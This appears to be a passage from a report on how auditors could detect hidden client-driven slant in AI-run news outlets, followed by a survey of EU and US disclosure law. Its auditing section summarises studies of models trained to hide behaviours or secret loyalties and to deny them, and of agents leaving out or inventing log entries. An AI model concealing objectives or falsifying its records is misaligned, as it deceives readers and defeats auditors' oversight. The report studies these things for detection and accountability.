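Invented companies avoid most of this problem, but an agent may still fill in details that the dossiers leave out. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model, told that a product cost $8 instead of $5, assumed that competitors' prices had changed too. An agent might similarly assume that Birch's partners are larger or work on rougher routes. The dossiers should therefore state each company's size, age and location, although this can make those facts seem more important than they are.

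*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that any edit changes the wording as well as the meaning. The auditor can estimate the effect of wording alone by making trivial edits, such as changing a street address, and counting how often the outcome changes. A third copy of each dossier that names no partner would help show whether the agents are hard on Birch's side or easy on Alder's. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design, in which models rate identical statements with and without a named author.

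The dossiers should also look like ordinary news material. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing and gender. Agents that recognise an audit might likewise treat Birch's partners better than usual.

Even a well-designed test can miss a narrow order. If the prompt tells the agents to pursue Birch and nobody else, they may treat its partners fairly, so a small gap would not clear the *Post*. The auditor would have to find that order in the records.

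### Separating the operator from the model

The 38-point gap could come from the *Post*'s instructions or from a bias against anything connected with Birch that the model acquired in training. To find out which, the auditor repeats the test with the same model and dossiers but replaces the instructions with a neutral brief, such as "decide whether this company deserves an investigation".

| Instructions | Birch's partners pursued | Alder's partners pursued | Gap |
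|---|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s own | 41 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 38 points |
| Neutral brief | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 4 points |

On these invented figures, the *Post*'s instructions add about 34 points to the gap. This estimate is less precise than the original gap because it combines the uncertainty of two tests, and its margin of error gives a range of about 8 to 60 points. If the neutral brief had also produced a gap of around 38 points, the model would be the more likely cause, though the operator would still be responsible for choosing it.

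Articles alone cannot show whether a slant comes from the model or from the settings the operator applies to it. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proves that a slanted model running normally and a neutral model with adjusted settings can produce the same text with exactly the same probabilities. These settings change how likely the model is to choose particular words, and they don't appear in the prompt. An auditor who has read every instruction should therefore also check how the operator runs the model.

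### Which line of the prompt causes the slant?

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) introduces a program that traces a slanted output to particular parts of a prompt. The program replaces one part with underscores, runs the model several times and uses a classifier to count how many outputs still lean the same way. If the count falls below a chosen threshold, the program treats the hidden part as an explanation. It then tries combinations of the remaining parts.

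In one test, two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, wrote news articles from headlines, with individual words hidden to see which ones affected the slant. Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, each model wrote right-leaning articles in eight of ten runs. Hiding "RFK" cut LLaMA's count to three, and hiding "Trump" cut OLMo's to zero. But hiding the word "to" cut OLMo's count almost as much, to one. Small models may react to a gap in the text as well as to the missing word, so an auditor should also try rephrasing a suspicious line.

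Goethals and colleagues then tested whether the words their program had flagged also affected articles written from new headlines. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles from 49.8% of the headlines containing the most flagged words, compared with 38.3% of randomly chosen ones. When the researchers replaced the flagged words with synonyms, the share fell from 49.8% to 31.4%. This is fairly good evidence that the words themselves affected the articles' slant, though the result depends on the classifier's labels and may not hold for larger models.

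At the *Post*, the auditor could hide one line of the system prompt at a time and repeat the paired test. A 40-line prompt would take 4,000 runs. If two lines each produce the slant on their own, hiding either one will change little, and the auditor will have to test pairs. Forty lines make 780 pairs, which would take another 78,000 runs, so it makes sense to start with the lines that look most suspicious.

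Asking the model which lines affected it would be quicker but unreliable. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a maths problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved correctly. GPT-5.5 then answered wrongly in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the addition would change their answer, both models answered no. Examining a model's internal activity may not help much either. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), tools that did this were no better than a transcript alone at predicting which prompt changes would affect Gemma 3 27B's behaviour.

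Slant may also come from the documents rather than the prompt. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) tested agents with documents selected to favour either office work or remote work. The selection moved one model's decision about work policy by a full point on the study's scale but barely affected another's. The paired test as described would miss this kind of slant, because every dossier replaces the *Post*'s usual sources. The auditor can check for it by rerunning past searches with the usual source list and then with a broader one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how to estimate the influence of every passage with fewer runs.

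### Finding an objective that training has hidden

A slant built into the model would not appear in any prompt, so researchers train models to have a hidden behavior and test whether auditors can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism towards laws regulating AI. An AI auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the group of models trained most effectively to hide their behaviour, the auditor's success rate averaged 22.2% across all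 tools.

The scoring behind these success rates was generous, because the auditor could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A list of nine false accusations and one correct one would be of little use against a publisher. However, the auditor was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

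Auditors are better at detecting a hidden loyalty when they already suspect whom it favours. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician, but only in conversations with certain kinds of users. Five standard questioning methods found nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name, and then each detected the loyalty in only 0% to 17% of attempts. When the auditor also knew what triggered the behaviour, comparing the politician with four others helped, because the loyalty appeared in 18% of attempts for the right name and 4% to 8% for the others.

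This comparison is a paired test, and the *Post*'s auditor has the advantage of knowing which two names to try. If the *Post* has trained its own model, the auditor should also ask for the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate samples of their data for signs of trouble, and they had planted five of the seven samples it rated most worrying. When planted material made up only about 3% of the data, it accounted for one of the three most worrying samples, but a single suspicious example would be enough reason to look further.

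### Making sure the records are real

Everything so far assumes that the *Post* has given the auditor its real system. An operator could instead hand over a copy with the bias removed, just as published texts such as Redazione Zero's charter or xAI's system prompts may differ from the instructions in use. The auditor can check by rerunning old stories to see whether the copy makes roughly the same choices as the *Post* did. This check can fail if the model has changed since then, and the auditor may not be able to tell that it has, because providers' version labels do not reliably identify which model is running, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026).

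Secure hardware could help outsiders check which prompt an outlet uses, because it runs a program in a sealed part of the processor and signs a statement identifying the program. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using it when public agencies assess grant applications with AI. Each assessment would come with a signed, timestamped record of the model, scoring rules, prompt template and input, stored as digital fingerprints instead of text so the agency can keep its rules private. If an outlet did this for every article, it could not easily publish one prompt and use another. As Bicakci acknowledges, the record would not show that the instructions were fair. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit's tests inside secure hardware as well and publishing the result in a public log.

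Few small outlets could do this today. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google rents out suitable hardware but does not offer this protection for ordinary requests to Gemini, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a service. Bicakci cites such a service from Microsoft and notes that Anthropic has published a technical approach, but that is not yet a product a publisher can buy.

Operators can also edit their logs. One safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This makes tampering detectable but doesn't ensure that the entries were true when written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent program leave out or invent entries as it worked, and the hash chain still passed as valid on all 28 false records. An operator can also rewrite the whole chain undetected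 unless somebody outside holds a copy of its fingerprint.

Logs can also be incomplete by accident. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, failed to record some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. Careful reading often misses such problems. When the researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records, one of the best AI readers noticed 49% of the changes, and a panel of people noticed 37%.

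Checking agents' logs against a second record kept by someone else worked far better. Dai and colleagues used a separate ledger of everything that passed between the agent program and the model. They caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

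The *Post*'s auditor may be able to get a second record from the companies that supply its model, search tool and email. If the *Post*'s log lists 6,000 searches in March and the search company billed it for 9,000, then 3,000 searches are unaccounted for. But an operator could do Alder's work through a separate account that the auditor never hears about. Even with complete records, the auditor could not establish why somebody wrote an instruction.

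### Protecting confidential sources

Full access could expose people who trusted the outlet. If a Birch engineer secretly sent the *Post* an inspection report, the engineer's name might be in the email log, and Birch's lawyers would want to see it. A company with something to hide could demand an audit mainly to find out who had talked. This risk is a good reason to withhold some records, but an operator working for Alder could use it as an excuse to withhold all of them.

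The *Post* can resolve part of this conflict by separating the records by sensitivity. Prompts, scoring rules and overrides seldom identify a source, so the outlet would need a specific reason to withhold them. Messages and unpublished documents are more sensitive, but an independent auditor could read them in confidence and report only the conclusions, provided that neither Birch nor the *Post* alone chooses the auditor.

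Outlets can also remove sensitive text without destroying the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that permanently erases the content of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain can still be verified and each decision remains on record. The remaining details may still identify someone. If the agents started searching for a particular inspection report ten minutes after an email arrived, Birch could check who had opened the report that morning.

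The paired test avoids most of this conflict because the auditor invents the dossiers. An outlet could let an auditor run the test several times a year, on dates the auditor chooses, without showing the auditor any messages from sources.

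## What outlets must disclose, and to whom

The *Quayside Post*'s auditor could get access only with the outlet's permission or a court order. Without either, Birch's managers have to rely on what the law makes outlets publish. They want to know whether AI wrote the articles, who paid for them and what the operator told the agents to look for. As of December 2026, European law requires many outlets to disclose AI-written text, and American law sometimes requires disclosure of who paid, but hardly any rule covers the operator's instructions.

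### The European duty to label AI text

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required outlets to disclose when AI has written or altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret public interest broadly enough to include consumer safety, so articles about ferry accidents would qualify. Outlets must show the label when readers first see the text, and a line in the terms of use does not count. The duty also applies to outlets outside the EU that expect readers there. The guidelines are non-binding, and the European Commission (2026) said in the accompanying communication that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages, but the duty itself did not depend on their adoption.

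An outlet needs no label if a named person or company holds editorial responsibility and either a human has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled its content. The Commission interprets this exception to mean that a reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" are not enough, and a substantial AI edit after the review cancels the exception. Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) finds the threshold vague. It quotes the researcher Krisztina Rozgonyi as saying that ordinary professional editing should qualify, and suggests that smaller outlets may now have to put their editorial policies in writing.

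Redazione Zero must label its articles because nobody reads them before publication. *Journal Métro* would not have to, because its editor verifies every draft. RuntimeWire would have to label the low-risk stories that its AI editor publishes on its own, at least for European readers. Acutus stopped publishing before the labeling requirement took effect, but its hurried corrections would have been hard to defend as a review of the substance.

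The label doesn't disclose funding. The duty to disclose falls on whoever decides to use the AI system and how. In the guidelines' example, a company that commissions an advertisement but lets the agency decide whether to use AI has no such duty. By the same reasoning, Alder could pay for the *Coastal Inquirer*'s articles and have no duty to disclose, as long as it let the operator decide whether and how to use AI. The operator doesn't have to publish any prompts.

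The rule on published text also excludes private correspondence, such as the interview request from "Michael Chen". The same article of the Act separately requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. An organisation that builds such a system for its own use can count as a provider. If Chen was software and had written to somebody in Europe after 2 August, the email would probably have had to disclose that Chen was an AI system.

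The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A site with a turnover of €200,000 could therefore be fined at most €6,000, which a client like Alder could treat as a running cost. *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) argues that the new provisions can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies, including foreign interference.

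Outlets can also sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must use the EU's icon for AI content or an equivalent, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. A standard icon makes labels easier to recognise, though the same icon would appear on *Birch Watch* and the *Inquirer*.

### Owners, but not clients

The European Union's 2024 Media Freedom Act requires some of the disclosures that the label leaves out. An outlet must publish its legal name, its beneficial owners and any shareholders who can influence its strategy. It must also publish its yearly income from state advertising and from advertising by public authorities outside the EU. The Act's preamble says this information helps readers put the content in context, so MediaLaws' *How to interpret the duties of media service providers* argues that they should be able to find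 it while they are reading.

These rules would reveal Alder's role if it owned the *Inquirer*, but Alder is a client, and the list does not include private companies that pay for articles without holding shares. The nearest provision requires news outlets to take measures "that they deem appropriate" to ensure that they disclose conflicts of interest. Alder's payment is plainly such a conflict, but the *Inquirer*'s operator would choose the measures.

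The same provision aims to let editors decide freely within an outlet's "established editorial line". At a newspaper, that phrase distinguishes the owner's general outlook from the daily choice of stories. At an automated publication, the operator can write both the outlook and the targets to investigate into the same prompt, and the Act does not require the operator to show that prompt to anyone.

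Outlets can also make a public declaration to the largest online platforms, which must then take extra steps before suspending an outlet's content. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) describe a form with checkboxes for an outlet to declare that it discloses its owners, that it does not publish AI content without human review or editorial control, and that it is editorially independent of governments, political parties and organisations that non-EU countries control or finance. The *Inquirer* could truthfully tick the box on independence, since Alder is none of these. Supporting evidence is optional, and a platform should not reject a declaration for lacking it. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, van Drunen (2026) objects that leaving such procedures to platforms could strengthen their power over journalism.

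Enforcement is uneven. Cullen International's *Implementation of European Media Freedom Act* (2025) compared 12 member states and found that only Denmark and Finland had completed their legislation. *El reglamento europeo de libertad de medios llega a su primer aniversario* (Varela, 2026) reports that in August 2026, a year after the Act took full effect, Spain still had no implementing law, and its planned regulator lacked the legal authority and resources to do the job. Hungary has asked the EU's highest court to annul key parts of the Act, according to the civil-liberties group Liberties. MediaLaws concludes that the ownership rules depend on where an outlet is established, so an American site with European readers would probably be exempt from them, although it would still have to label its AI text.

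### Foreign clients and election spending

American law is better at revealing clients, as long as they are foreign or trying to influence an election. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 generally requires people who do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign client to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, their activities and their pay, as the trade site Everything-PR explains in *What FARA Actually Requires in 2026*. They must also file their contracts and put a notice on the material they distribute, which is why readers can find out who is behind the Hanover Institute. A contract may show what the client ordered, but the firm does not have to file the prompts it gave its AI agents.

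The law exempts American news organisations if US citizens own at least 80% of them and no foreign client owns, directs or finances them. A site with a secret foreign client would lose the exemption, but someone would first have to discover the client. Prosecutors have also applied the law to individual writers. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) describes the 2024 indictment of Sue Terry, a former CIA analyst accused of promoting policies in published articles at the direction of a South Korean intelligence officer. Terry asked the court to dismiss the charges. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department was considering a final rule that would clarify how to label digital media.

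If Alder is an American company, none of this applies to it. Campaign-finance law would not help either, because Birch is not running for office. Federal law requires political committees to report whom they pay, and requires anyone else to report independent spending above $250 a year on messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. But news stories, commentary and editorials are exempt unless a party, committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet.

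The exemption exists because a newspaper would otherwise have to report every editorial endorsement as campaign spending. But in *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a special election edition that an anti-abortion group had produced separately from its regular newsletter and sent to a much wider audience. The exemption for Acutus's articles on Senate candidates would depend partly on whether a political committee controlled the site, which nobody has established. A committee's reports would normally name the vendor it paid, but not the site the vendor used.

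| Rule | Was AI used? | Who paid? | What was the AI told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless a human reviewed the text | No | No |
| EU Media Freedom Act | Only in optional declarations to platforms | Owners and public advertisers; private clients only as a conflict of interest | No |
| US foreign-agent law | No | Yes, if the client is foreign | Only what the contract mentions |
| US campaign-finance law | No | Yes, for election spending outside the press exemption | No |

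The US Constitution mostly protects an outlet's instructions to its AI from forced disclosure. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because choosing what to print is part of a free press. The Court applied similar reasoning to social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the protection would still hold if a platform's owners left the decisions to an AI tool. Her doubt might weaken the protection for a story an agent chose by itself, but it would do little to weaken it for a system prompt, which a person wrote to express what the outlet should cover.

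A libel case is one exception. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a public figure suing for libel to ask journalists about their editorial decisions, so a court could probably order an outlet to hand over its prompts. But Birch would need a false statement to sue over, and a hidden commission can be carried out competently using only true statements.

### Voluntary standards and what readers make of labels

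The voluntary standards come closer to covering instructions than the law does. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, launched the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism with 16 partner organisations in November 2023. The charter asks outlets to disclose any significant use of AI and to keep a public record of the systems they use, including each system's purposes, scope and conditions of use. An honest entry for the *Inquirer*'s search agent would have to mention Birch. But the charter does not ask for the prompts themselves, and nobody checks whether outlets that endorse it keep the record.

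The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the same group started, asks outlets about their owners, income and editorial safeguards, and outlets can then pay for an independent audit. About 2,000 outlets had joined by 2025, but only a small minority had passed the audit. Ratings services such as NewsGuard score sites partly on whether they disclose who owns and finances them. A new site like the *Quayside Post* may have no rating, and a rater who relies on the site's own statements would miss a secret client.

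Newsrooms' own policies are uneven. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey published in January 2025, more than 80% of over 200 journalists in the Global South and emerging economies used AI, but only 13% had an official AI policy at work. The study of AI use in American newspapers mentioned earlier found disclosures in only five of the 100 flagged articles it checked by hand. Some outlets also leave out who funds their reporting. Briceno (2026), in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, reported for Fox News that *Time* and The Verge did not tell readers that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor paid for some of their reporters covering AI. That description fits the Tarbell Center.

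Outlets have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, because readers rate articles less favourably when they are labelled as AI-generated. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Many participants assumed that the label meant AI had done everything.

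In *"Or they could just not use it?"* (2023), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found a similar loss of trust, although their American participants did not think the labelled articles were less accurate or more biased. Listing an article's sources largely offset the loss. This suggests readers respond well to information that helps them judge an article, but neither experiment tested a notice about who paid or what the AI was told.

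This penalty and the European exception for reviewed text give an operator a reason to hire someone to approve articles so it can drop the label. If the reviewer really checks the facts, the articles become more accurate, but readers learn no more about why the outlet chose Birch.

### The argument for publishing the instructions

Because existing rules leave this gap, one could argue that the law should make automated publications publish their standing instructions, meaning the system prompts, source lists and scoring rules that apply to every story:

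1. Readers have a legitimate interest in knowing whether an outlet chose its target before looking at any evidence.
2. At an automated publication, the standing instructions largely determine which targets the agents pursue and what they find.
3. Readers cannot reliably work out the instructions from the articles, an AI label or the owner's name.
4. Software rarely refuses or leaks an improper assignment, so readers lose a check that human staff sometimes provide.
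5. Outlets can publish their instructions cheaply and without exposing sources.
6. Publication would expose or deter enough hidden commissions to justify the burden on honest outlets.

The third premise is the most secure, because the same five true articles can come from a fair search or a directed one. Experiments on search agents support the second premise, though none used a working newsroom. An operator can also supply stories by hand, as Merket did with the Black Hat disclosure. The fourth premise is only partly true, because many reporters also comply and some commercial models refuse requests for fake identities.

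The fifth premise holds for general rules. xAI already posts Grok's prompts, and Redazione Zero publishes its charter. But the premise fails for instructions about a live investigation. If *Birch Watch* had to publish "look for altered inspection certificates from March", Birch could destroy the certificates. A workable rule would have to cover only standing instructions or allow delayed publication, and an operator could then move the sentence that steers coverage into an instruction for a single story.

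If the *Post* published its prompts, scoring rules, source list and choice of model, anyone could run the paired test with invented companies without asking for access. They might find that an innocent-looking line such as "give priority to north shore safety problems" doubles the number of stories about Birch's partners. This advantage, which the argument does not mention, makes the sixth premise more plausible, but it depends on the *Post* publishing the instructions it really uses.

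### Press freedom, selective enforcement and evasion

Publishers can object that a government that can demand to see their editorial instructions has power over the press. American courts would probably agree. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California likely violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. In 2019, another appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers publish details about their online political advertisements. A law requiring newsrooms to disclose their prompts would be more intrusive than either. In Europe, the Media Freedom Act forbids member states to interfere in editorial policies, and its preamble states that the act should not be read as encouraging them to regulate the content of press publications.

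Supporters can reply that disclosure rules don't control what an outlet prints. The Supreme Court accepted this distinction for election advertising in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which struck down limits on corporate spending but upheld the disclosure rules. The reply works well for a funder's name but less well for instructions, because an editor who knows that officials will read them may avoid writing down any that would anger those officials. A press council or auditor could instead require outlets to publish their instructions as a condition of certification, which outlets could decline.

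Governments might also enforce the rule mainly against their critics. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) shows how much can depend on the people in charge, because the Justice Department's enforcement priorities changed considerably in under two years while the statute stayed the same. Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) warns that the law, read literally, could require registration for some routine activities of think tanks, universities and advocacy groups. In February 2025, the attorney general limited criminal charges under it to cases of traditional espionage, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach*. Arnold & Porter's *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI’s 7th National Forum on FARA* (2025) reports that a later presidential memorandum singled out non-governmental organisations with close ties to foreign governments as possible targets.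 In September 2026, the Justice Department issued a warning that named public demonstrations as covered activity, according to Everything-PR's *DOJ FARA Warning* (2026).

An independent regulator and a rule that applied to every outlet above a fixed size would reduce this danger. But somebody would still have to decide which outlets are automated enough to count and which prompts are "standing". An investigation can also use up a one-person outlet's time and money, even if it ends without a fine.

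The most practical objection to requiring outlets to publish their prompts is evasion, since an operator who invents reporters will also invent a prompt. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two covert campaigns that used fake journalists to plant propaganda in established media. OpenAI rated their severity 4 and 5 out of 6, and these were its first reports of campaigns it considered high-impact. The requirement would not have exposed either campaign, even if every outlet had complied, because the slant came in articles from outside contributors.

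Supporters of disclosure rules can fairly answer that tax and company laws are also easy to break, and that a false statement gives investigators a specific claim to prove false. If an outlet's published prompt differed from the one in its logs, that would be strong evidence of deception. But someone has to check the logs, and without routine inspections the burden would fall mainly on honest outlets.

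A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could make automated publications keep dated copies of their instructions for a few years and produce them only if a court orders it, with protection for sources. Officials could not browse editors' priorities, and outlets would not have to warn the companies they were investigating. But this duty would help only someone who already had grounds for a lawsuit, so the law would also need to make outlets name any client who pays for particular coverage. Even if the *Inquirer* published all its prompts, for example, its readers would not learn about Alder.
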